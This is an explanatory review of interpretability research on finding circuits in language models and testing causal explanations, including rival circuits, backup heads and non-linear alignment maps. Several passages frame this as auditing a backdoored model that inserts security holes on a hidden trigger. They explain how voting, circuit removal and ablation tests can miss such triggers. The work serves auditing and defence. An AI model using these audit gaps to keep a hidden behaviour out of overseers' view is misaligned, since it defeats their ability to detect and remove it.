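Auditors of language models have to use circuits without such proofs, and these circuits can fail on prompts slightly different from the ones used to find them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of each of four simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or recalling which object is in which box. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, but not the task. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others.

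In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other. In 86 pairs, just one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Some of these failures may be slight, because a circuit counted as failing if it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the measured noise. Others were large. One Qwen circuit scored 0.93 on prompts about the first box in a list and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every component ablated.

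A circuit with a high score can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with box prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone. Those separate circuits scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's task. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of them, so the search had merged two mechanisms.

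To fix this, they group the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed in both directions, this mostly separated the two variants into different groups. For the other pairs, the circuits were often no more distinct than circuits from random groups.

Adolfi and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the gap in difficulty between local and global circuits. But many of them may occur simply because the search didn't include the other prompts, so nothing required the circuit to work on them. In those cases, the auditor needs more varied prompts rather than a faster algorithm.

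Small changes to the list of prompts can also alter the circuit itself. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prevent this by voting. They run a discovery tool on many random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in nearly all the resulting circuits. If a component's share of the votes exceeds $\tau$, and each run leaves out each example with probability $p$, the component stays in the circuit after any

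$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of examples. Suppose $p = 0.9$ and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaces five examples, 59% of runs leave out all five and give the same result as before. At most 41% of the votes can change, so the component keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. With six replacements the majority is no longer certain.

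In tests on image models and GPT-2, the voting produced circuits with up to 80% fewer components and up to 56% higher accuracy than the same tools without it. The circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. The guarantee covers only a few edits to the list of examples, not new kinds of prompt. Voting could also discard the components an auditor most wants to find, such as those that respond only to a secret trigger. If only two prompts in a thousand contain the trigger, most random subsets of a tenth of the prompts will include neither prompt, and the voting will discard those components.

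### Backups that single ablations miss

Testing components one at a time takes little compute, but it can give the wrong answer when one component stands in for another. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare this to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so a test that removes only Suzy's throw shows no effect.

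When GPT-2 completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives an apple to someone, certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. If a researcher disables them, backup heads take over. In single tests, the main heads had an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups, so ranking heads by these scores puts the backups first. Holding other heads at their original values during the test can keep the backups from taking over. Averaged over many choices of heads to hold fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

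There are too many combinations of attention heads to test them all. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which samples sets of heads, measures the effect of patching each set, and gradually favours the heads in the most effective sets. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact tests of every head. On smaller models, it was slower than exact testing.

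Accounting for combinations of heads improved the results less than the GPT-2 example might suggest. One measure was how much of a behaviour disappeared after patching the top-ranked heads, with extra weight on small circuits. Across 15 model-task pairs, JuntaLearner with one setting per model averaged 0.65 on this measure, while ranking heads by single ablations averaged 0.64. Holding other heads fixed even lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama. Single ablations were usually a good guide in these tests, though backup heads can badly distort the ranking in a particular case.

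The comparison also showed that the best circuit depends on what it is for. A rival method, trained to find heads that preserve a behaviour when the others are patched, beat JuntaLearner at preserving behaviour in 8 of the 15 cases. JuntaLearner, trained to find heads whose patching destroys the behaviour, beat the rival at destroying it in 12 of the 15. A set of heads can be enough to produce a behaviour even if other parts of the network can still produce it when those heads are patched.

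Other researchers save time by avoiding interventions during the search. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations on many inputs and uses regression to predict those of later components from those of a few earlier ones. They tested it on 17 partly artificial transformers with known circuits, 16 for made-up tasks and one for the name-copying task. CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds per case and made about 3.2 connection errors on average, most of them missing connections. The strongest method based on interventions took 49.1 seconds and made about 3.0 errors.

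CircuitLasso also ran on models with up to 9 billion parameters, but it finds correlations, some of them accidental. In GPT-2 it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues caution against reading the strength of a connection as its exact causal effect. An auditor can use such a circuit to decide which components to test, but must intervene on them before making a causal claim.

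### A working circuit or the smallest one

An auditor can show that a model has a behaviour without finding a circuit, so circuits matter mainly for claims about what causes the behaviour. Suppose the claim is that forty neurons make a model insert security holes when a prompt names a certain company. The auditor can patch those neurons' activations from prompts with the name into runs on new prompts without it and see whether the holes appear, then switch the neurons off on prompts with the name and see whether the holes disappear. Running the model on unrelated tasks with the neurons off shows whether this does wider damage. None of these tests requires the smallest circuit, so the hardness of finding it does not prevent this kind of audit.

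A circuit has to be small enough for an auditor to understand. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections in each model, which for Llama-3.1-8B means about 50,000 of roughly a million connections between components. Nobody can understand a circuit of that size, and cutting it to 40,000 would not help. The auditor needs a circuit orders of magnitude smaller, or a description of what the circuit's parts do, and the theorems about exact minimum size have little bearing on either.

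Hardness matters more when a developer claims to have removed a behaviour by disabling its circuit. Tests can show that the model no longer misbehaves on the prompts tried. The developer can show that no other circuit could produce the behaviour only if the disabled circuit was necessary. Finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard even for a single input, and confirming that a given circuit is necessary means ruling out every sufficient circuit among the remaining neurons. Without that check, a dormant alternative like $v_2$ and $v_4$ in the toy network may remain, and further training could bring it into use.

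An auditor can still check a short list of suspected components thoroughly. Twenty components can be switched off in about a million combinations, few enough to test on a small model. The tests would reveal any backup on the list, but not one that the auditor left off or one that takes over only on untested prompts.

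## Many circuits that explain the same behaviour

Several circuits may reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. If so, finding one does not show an auditor which parts the model relies on or what would happen if a developer removed those parts. Researchers have counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search completely, and have since looked for alternative circuits in language models.

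### Two pathways and a tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input bit, $X$, and two internal neurons, $A$ and $B$, that both copy $X$. The output is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1, so it always equals $X$.

The circuit containing only $A$ gives the right output for both inputs when everything outside it is set to zero. So do the circuit containing only $B$ and the circuit containing both. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. No reasonable preference can break this tie, because swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged.

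Interventions on single neurons do break it. The table shows the output of the full network and of each circuit when a researcher forces one neuron to a value. Forcing a neuron outside a circuit does not affect that circuit's output, because the neuron is off.

| | No intervention | $A$ set to 1 | $A$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
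| $A$ alone | $X$ | 1 | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| $B$ alone | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | 1 | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |

Only the pair matches the full network in every column. Preferring small circuits had therefore eliminated the only one that passes all the tests.

Adding a test can reduce the number of circuits that pass but never increase it. When the available tests cannot distinguish the remaining circuits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, for instance by stating that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network a pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

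### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this ambiguity in trained networks with only a few neurons. They compared two strategies for explaining networks. In a circuit-first search, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and then works out what each neuron in it computes. In an algorithm-first search, the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for neurons whose activations correspond to its steps.

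A circuit passed their test if it gave the right output on every input. To test an algorithm, they used interchange-intervention accuracy. The researcher runs the algorithm on a source input $s$, records the value of step $k$, and inserts that value while the algorithm processes a base input $b$. The researcher then does the same in the network with the neurons assigned to step $k$, and checks whether the two outputs agree. The accuracy is the share of input pairs for which they do:

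$$\mathrm{IIA}_k = \frac{1}{|V|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in V} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{Alg}_{k \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{Net}_{k \leftarrow s}(b)\bigr]$$

where $V$ is the set of possible inputs. An algorithm matches perfectly if the accuracy is 1 for every step.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the bits are equal and reverses the answer.

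The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. Méloux and colleagues then assigned logic gates to the neurons of each circuit in every way that fitted the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tried only two algorithms. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

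One neuron from a second XOR network shows how a single circuit can have many readings. Its inputs are two other neurons, $P$ and $Q$. $P$ is 1 unless both input bits are 1, and $Q$ is 1 only when both are 0. Since $Q$ is never 1 while $P$ is 0, the gates "$P$ or $Q$" and "$P$" always give the same result, and both fit the neuron. The neuron's activation has three levels, so a researcher can place the cutoff between 0 and 1 in two places. With the higher cutoff, the neuron computes "$P$ and not $Q$", which is already XOR, and the output neuron may just copy it. On another reading, the output neuron does not use this neuron and instead reverses the value of a different one.

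Further tests would rule out some of these readings. A researcher could patch $P$ and $Q$ from different inputs to create the combination that never occurs naturally, then see whether "$P$ or $Q$" or "$P$" fits better. But interventions did not remove all the ambiguity, because the 159 assignments in the algorithm-first search had already passed every interchange test.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search covered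 only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

Méloux and colleagues found the opposite effect when they trained networks to compute more logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not clearly change after that. A network with more tasks probably has less spare capacity for each one.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons. In the three small layers, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Joining any of these to the unchanged earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely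 different explanation.

These results do not settle what to expect from language models, which are far larger than the XOR networks but also perform far more tasks.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections between its components, so nobody can list all its circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead searched for different circuits that explain the same behaviour. Their method finds one circuit, then repeats the search with a penalty for every connection it reuses. They applied it to the name-copying task with Mary and John.

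Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. For each of eight other tasks, the two circuits found overlapped by 5% to 11% and were right at least 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that such rivals should exist. Their theorem assumes that, near the inputs in question, the connections' separate contributions to the evidence for an answer add up, so only the total matters. Suppose 20 connections each contribute a whole number of points from 0 to 50. They can form about a million circuits but only 1,001 totals, so more than a thousand circuits must share a total. Real contributions are not whole numbers, but two circuits with almost equal totals still give the same answer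 unless the model is nearly undecided.

A low overlap can exaggerate how different the circuits are. When Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the name-copying task, only 11 of the 7,382 connections involved appeared in all of them. Yet with everything except those 11 switched off, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The 20 circuits may therefore be one small mechanism with different additions. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that even the most important connections are replaceable. When they prohibited the search from using three of the 11, it failed to find a good circuit for the whole task, but it succeeded once they split the task in two according to the order of the names.

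The number of rival circuits also depends on how strict the test is. With another discovery tool, the lowest overlap between circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for all possible next words. An auditor can therefore reduce the ambiguity by requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

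In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, the language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but removing a smaller group, or a completely different one, might have had the same effect.

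Yavuz (2026) investigated this in three smaller models by testing all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 neurons (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). The questions required two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify the main character as Simba and then name Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character?", and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

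| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Median size of smallest subset that flipped the answer (range) | Flipped answers with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

The last column counts the questions for which two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each flip the answer. Random groups of 12 neurons never flipped an answer.

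Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and the alternative. Two separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. This may be largely because the neurons' effects roughly added up, so two separate subsets could usually both flip an answer only if the whole group's effect was at least about twice the margin. The link is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen, and the questions differed in more than their margins.

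The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it changed activations only at the last word fragment of each prompt. It also could not find alternatives outside the 12 selected neurons. For nine of the confident answers, every pair of working subsets shared a neuron, but neurons elsewhere in the model might have had the same effect. Also, a subset that can push a model towards "Simba" is not necessarily part of what normally produces "Scar".

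In a separate experiment, Yavuz found a group of neurons that passed the usual checks but showed no sign of carrying relevant information. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The model needed the selected neurons to be on, but their activations were nearly the same for every question, so replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference.

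An auditor could make the same mistake with a hidden trigger. If zeroing some neurons stops the misbehaviour, those neurons may detect the trigger, or they may supply a constant signal that the model needs. Yavuz recommends also inserting values from other inputs, which for a trigger would be similar prompts without it. If the misbehaviour continues, the neurons probably do not carry information about the trigger.

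### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits with different connections may still work in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which are open language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model saw a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and had to produce D. The researchers varied only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words differed somewhat, which might suggest that the models use a separate mechanism for each.

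To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared for every set of words and added those that appeared for only one set. These additions improved copying on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own set. They also swapped activations between runs on rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. The researchers found no reliable evidence of separate mechanisms, and call the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

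Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same kind of words, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' performance. Repeating a search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a practical way to find the stable part of a circuit.

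A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those models. For the Pythia models, the tests could have missed advantages of about one to three percentage points, as well as differences at particular word positions or inside a component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result.

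Comparing algorithms requires a definition of when two of them count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from a sample. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more closely than those of the other model. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once for each model, and $s$ is the number of times the variant's own original is at least as close. The score is

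$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the original always wins, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, as expected when the activations do not distinguish the two models, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its elements. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the name-copying task, the average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

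If the method proves reliable, an auditor could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger model with a high score. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva need to know which components are outside the circuit. If a model has several circuits for a task, altering components outside one of them may damage another. Their theorems also give a weaker guarantee for broad interpretations like "it sorts the list", because similar activations ensure similar interpretations only if each interpretation leaves little freedom in how a network can implement it.

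### When an explanation only has to be useful

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results, which is that an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a model, even if other explanations do so equally well. Physicists similarly can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions, without needing to decide which one is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a version of this view, in which an explanation is a simplified model that answers a stated set of questions about the network. Anyone who wants to find the one algorithm that a network uses still needs evidence that rules out the others.

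The pragmatic reply works well for a finding of presence, which an auditor can confirm by running the prompt, however many circuits explain the result. It works less well for control. Suppose a model inserts a security hole whenever a prompt names a certain company. Neurons $A$ and $B$ both detect the name, and either is enough to trigger the behaviour. One team of auditors reports the circuit through $A$, and another reports the circuit through $B$. Both circuits correctly predict the model's behaviour on every prompt the teams try, but they give different predictions for what would happen if the developer removed $A$. The first team's circuit implies that the security holes would stop, while the second team's correctly implies that they would continue, because $B$ still detects the name. The second team's circuit is wrong about removing $B$ for the same reason.

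GPT-2 has a less tidy version of this problem. The three connections that Chen and colleagues prohibited in their search form a chain from the input, through two components, to the output. With everything else switched off, the chain chooses the right name 86.7% of the time, and it cannot work at all if any link is missing. An auditor who studied only this circuit would expect the removal of one link to destroy the behaviour. The researchers removed the links from the full model:

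| Connections removed from GPT-2 | Right name preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

As with the backup heads, single ablations are misleading here. Removing one link has almost no effect, but removing any two makes GPT-2 rank the wrong name above the right one most of the time.

However, removing one circuit can still disable a behaviour that other circuits also explain. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two large circuits from GPT-2, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. Their search had favoured circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, so each circuit probably included connections that the other needed. Removing any one of the 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and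 colleagues found also reduced copying to almost zero. In these experiments, the circuits overlapped enough, or at important enough points, that removing one disabled the others.

The pragmatic reply therefore works in an audit only if the tests include the change the developer plans to make. If the developer plans to delete some neurons, the auditor should delete them from the full model and try to trigger the behaviour with new prompts, instead of relying on how a circuit behaves in isolation. The auditor can also search again for a circuit, with a penalty for reusing the deleted parts. If the search finds one that works, the developer can delete that too, but each deletion risks damaging other abilities. If the search finds none, one may still exist, and ruling that out is computationally hard.

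## Matching any network to any algorithm

A circuit identifies which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what steps they carry out. Researchers use causal abstraction to identify the steps, but the small XOR networks matched two different algorithms. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task if the translation between activations and the algorithm's variables can be as complicated as necessary.

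### Swapping one step of a computation

Their main example is a task with four items. The answer is yes if the questions "are the first two equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer:

$$y = \bigl[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\bigr]$$

With letters as items, AABB and ABCD get a yes, and AABC gets a no.

One algorithm for this task checks whether the first two items are equal, stores the result, and then does the rest. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher picks a base input, such as AABC, and a source input, such as DEFF. The researcher replaces the algorithm's stored result for AABC ("equal") with the one for DEFF ("not equal"). The last two items of AABC are also unequal, so the algorithm's answer changes from no to yes. The answer for each original input is no, so a network that outputs yes after the corresponding swap cannot simply be copying the source's answer.

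To make that swap, the researcher has to know where the network stores the result, which may be spread over many neurons. An alignment map $\phi$ translates a layer's activations $h$ into an equal number of new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to the stored result. The researcher then takes the assigned coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and translates the mixture back into activations:

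$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{\text{assigned}},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

The network continues its computation from $h'$, and the swap counts towards the interchange-intervention accuracy if the answer is the one the algorithm predicts.

Researchers often find the map with distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It keeps the network fixed and trains the map on many swaps to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as closely as possible. A flexible enough map could therefore learn to produce the right answers itself.

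Researchers allow the map more or less freedom depending on what they assume about networks. Using the identity map, which leaves the activations as they are, assumes that each variable has its own neurons. A linear map, usually a rotation, allows a variable to lie along any direction, such as the sum of two neurons' activations. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information in directions or flat subspaces. A non-linear map can also bend and fold the space. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is not stored linearly. For example, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

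### Why a flexible map always succeeds

The theorem says that some alignment map gives a perfect match between an algorithm and a network if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. Text and digital images meet this condition.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
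- The network is deep and wide enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Because of the last condition, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that solves the same task as the network and gives the same outputs.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In a layer with two neurons, the map could give each input a code number and write it into both coordinates, so AABC might become (17, 17) and DEFF might become (42, 42). This is possible because each input produces different activations. The researcher assigns the first coordinate to the stored result, so the swap produces (42, 17).

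No input has the code (42, 17), so the map can translate it back into any activations that no input produces. The code contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. Input 42 has an unequal first pair and input 17 has an unequal last pair, so the answer should be yes. The map therefore translates (42, 17) into activations from which the network outputs yes, which exist by the third condition. Small changes to these activations leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many of them and an unused one is always available.

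The network passes every test of this kind, but only because of the map. A linear map cannot in general make a network pass, because it has to apply one simple rule to all activations rather than treat each mixture as a special case.

The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights and unlimited precision almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third condition can fail in language models, where some words may never be able to be the top prediction, but this seems to be rare in practice.

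### Maps that researchers can train

Nobody could write down the map in the proof, so the proof does not show that distributed alignment search would find anything like it. Sutter and colleagues first tested whether it would by using the equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons and over 99% accuracy.

The identity map generally did worst. Linear maps matched the network well to the algorithm that stores the answer to the first question, and to one that stores the answers to both, but the match was much worse in the third layer. A researcher would normally use this difference between layers to infer where the network holds these answers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the answers were held.

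Non-linear maps also reached over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. The theorem does not cover this case, because an untrained network cannot do the task. But every trial in the test included a swap, so the map only had to steer the network to the right answer, and the network never had to compute one from its own activations.

One algorithm, which copies the first item and then does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map stayed below about 55% even on the 1.28 million swaps it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, apparently because it could memorise a thousand cases but not a million.

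The map was also hard to fit to the trained network. In the network's third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same answers to both questions were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different answers. The identity of the first item could in principle still be recovered, but only from differences so small that a map of limited size could hardly use them. Limiting the map can therefore restore some of the test's power to reject an algorithm.

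The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. Given three pairs of items, let P, Q and R mean that the items in the first, second and third pair are the same. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second. In the layer where they had built in the steps, linear maps gave a perfect match for the formula each network was trained to use. For the other formula, the match was only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, both formulas matched both networks almost perfectly.

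The experiments on language models used the name-copying task. The algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, stores the result, and outputs the other name. Of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four.

In the largest model, a non-linear map with eight layers had close to perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned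 part of the task themselves.

### Ways to make the test harder to pass

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. In these experiments, that was enough to tell the right formula from the wrong one. But it assumes that models store variables linearly. If a model stores a variable in a circle, a linear test may miss it, and the researcher will reject an algorithm that the model does use.

Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the classifiers that read information from activations. Some measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and others counted how many bits it takes to describe the probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. Suppose a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%. The extra ten points could mean that the model stores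 some information non-linearly, or that the larger map has learned to do some of the computation itself.

Comparing the result with an untrained network helps separate these possibilities. If the same kind of map does equally well on random weights, its success on the trained model isn't evidence of what the model learned. The eight-layer map fails this check on the name-copying task. A large gap between the trained and untrained networks shows that training made the algorithm's variables easier to find, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

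Researchers can also test the map on inputs that share nothing with its training data. In the main experiments on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, even complicated maps failed on the untrained Pythia model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the match with the untrained model depended on memorised names.

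Testing on new inputs is not always enough, however. The equality task used random lists of numbers, so practically every test item was new, and the map still reached over 80% on an untrained network. A map that generalises may itself have learned a general rule, and equality is simple enough for a map to learn and apply to items it has never seen. The networks trained on known formulas also matched the wrong formula on new items.

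### Linear maps that connect unrelated signals

Linear maps can also find steps that a model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, using a false grammar rule that makes a verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman".

Suppose a model has one neuron $g$ that is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but has no effect on anything. Another signal, $n$, controls the verb. The model writes "are" if $n$ is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is −1 for both. Now take a linear map with the coordinates $g$ and $n - 1.5g$, and assign the first to the false rule:

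| | $g$ | $n - 1.5g$ | Resulting $n$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −2.5 | −1 | is |
| Man, with $g$ from woman | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | are |
| Woman, with $g$ from man | −1 | −2.5 | −4 | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the false rule predicts. The map connects a signal that separates the inputs to one that steers the output, although the model itself never connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever a model has one direction that separates the inputs into tight enough clusters and another that steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

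They found such a map for the false grammar rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. An auditor would not be fooled, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when nothing is swapped. An auditor is more likely to be fooled when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers and sounds plausible.

Addition in Llama-3.1-8B is such a case. The model adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural guess is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the "carry" value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the swaps worked with a slightly more flexible linear map, which allowed any linear combination of two coordinates.

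Sutter and colleagues then moved the activations within those two dimensions and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that do not. Moving the activations perpendicular to it raised or lowered the answer by ten. The two directions could line up in a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects. Maps could also connect the carry signal to changing the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

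Changing the values of the two dimensions is enough to change Llama's answer, but removing both lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop is strong evidence that the match was spurious, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, as backup heads do.

An earlier dispute concerned a special case of this problem. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention is not wrong just because it uses a direction with no effect. The objection to parasite features does not depend on this point. Both of their directions can be active in ordinary use, but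 the model does not normally connect them.

### Checking the tests on known systems

To find out which tests detect bad explanations, researchers need systems whose correct explanations they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty measures on ten such systems, including a simulated gas, populations of predators and prey, a 1970s processor chip, and a transformer compiled from a known program. They also prepared wrong explanations for each system.

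They then planted six subtle faults in small artificial systems. Interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two. It checks only the final output, so it can miss errors in intermediate steps, and it does not change the parts that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error, which can change several variables at once and sets the left-out parts to random values. If those parts are irrelevant, the system should still follow the algorithm. This measure detected all six faults, but missed two without the random values.

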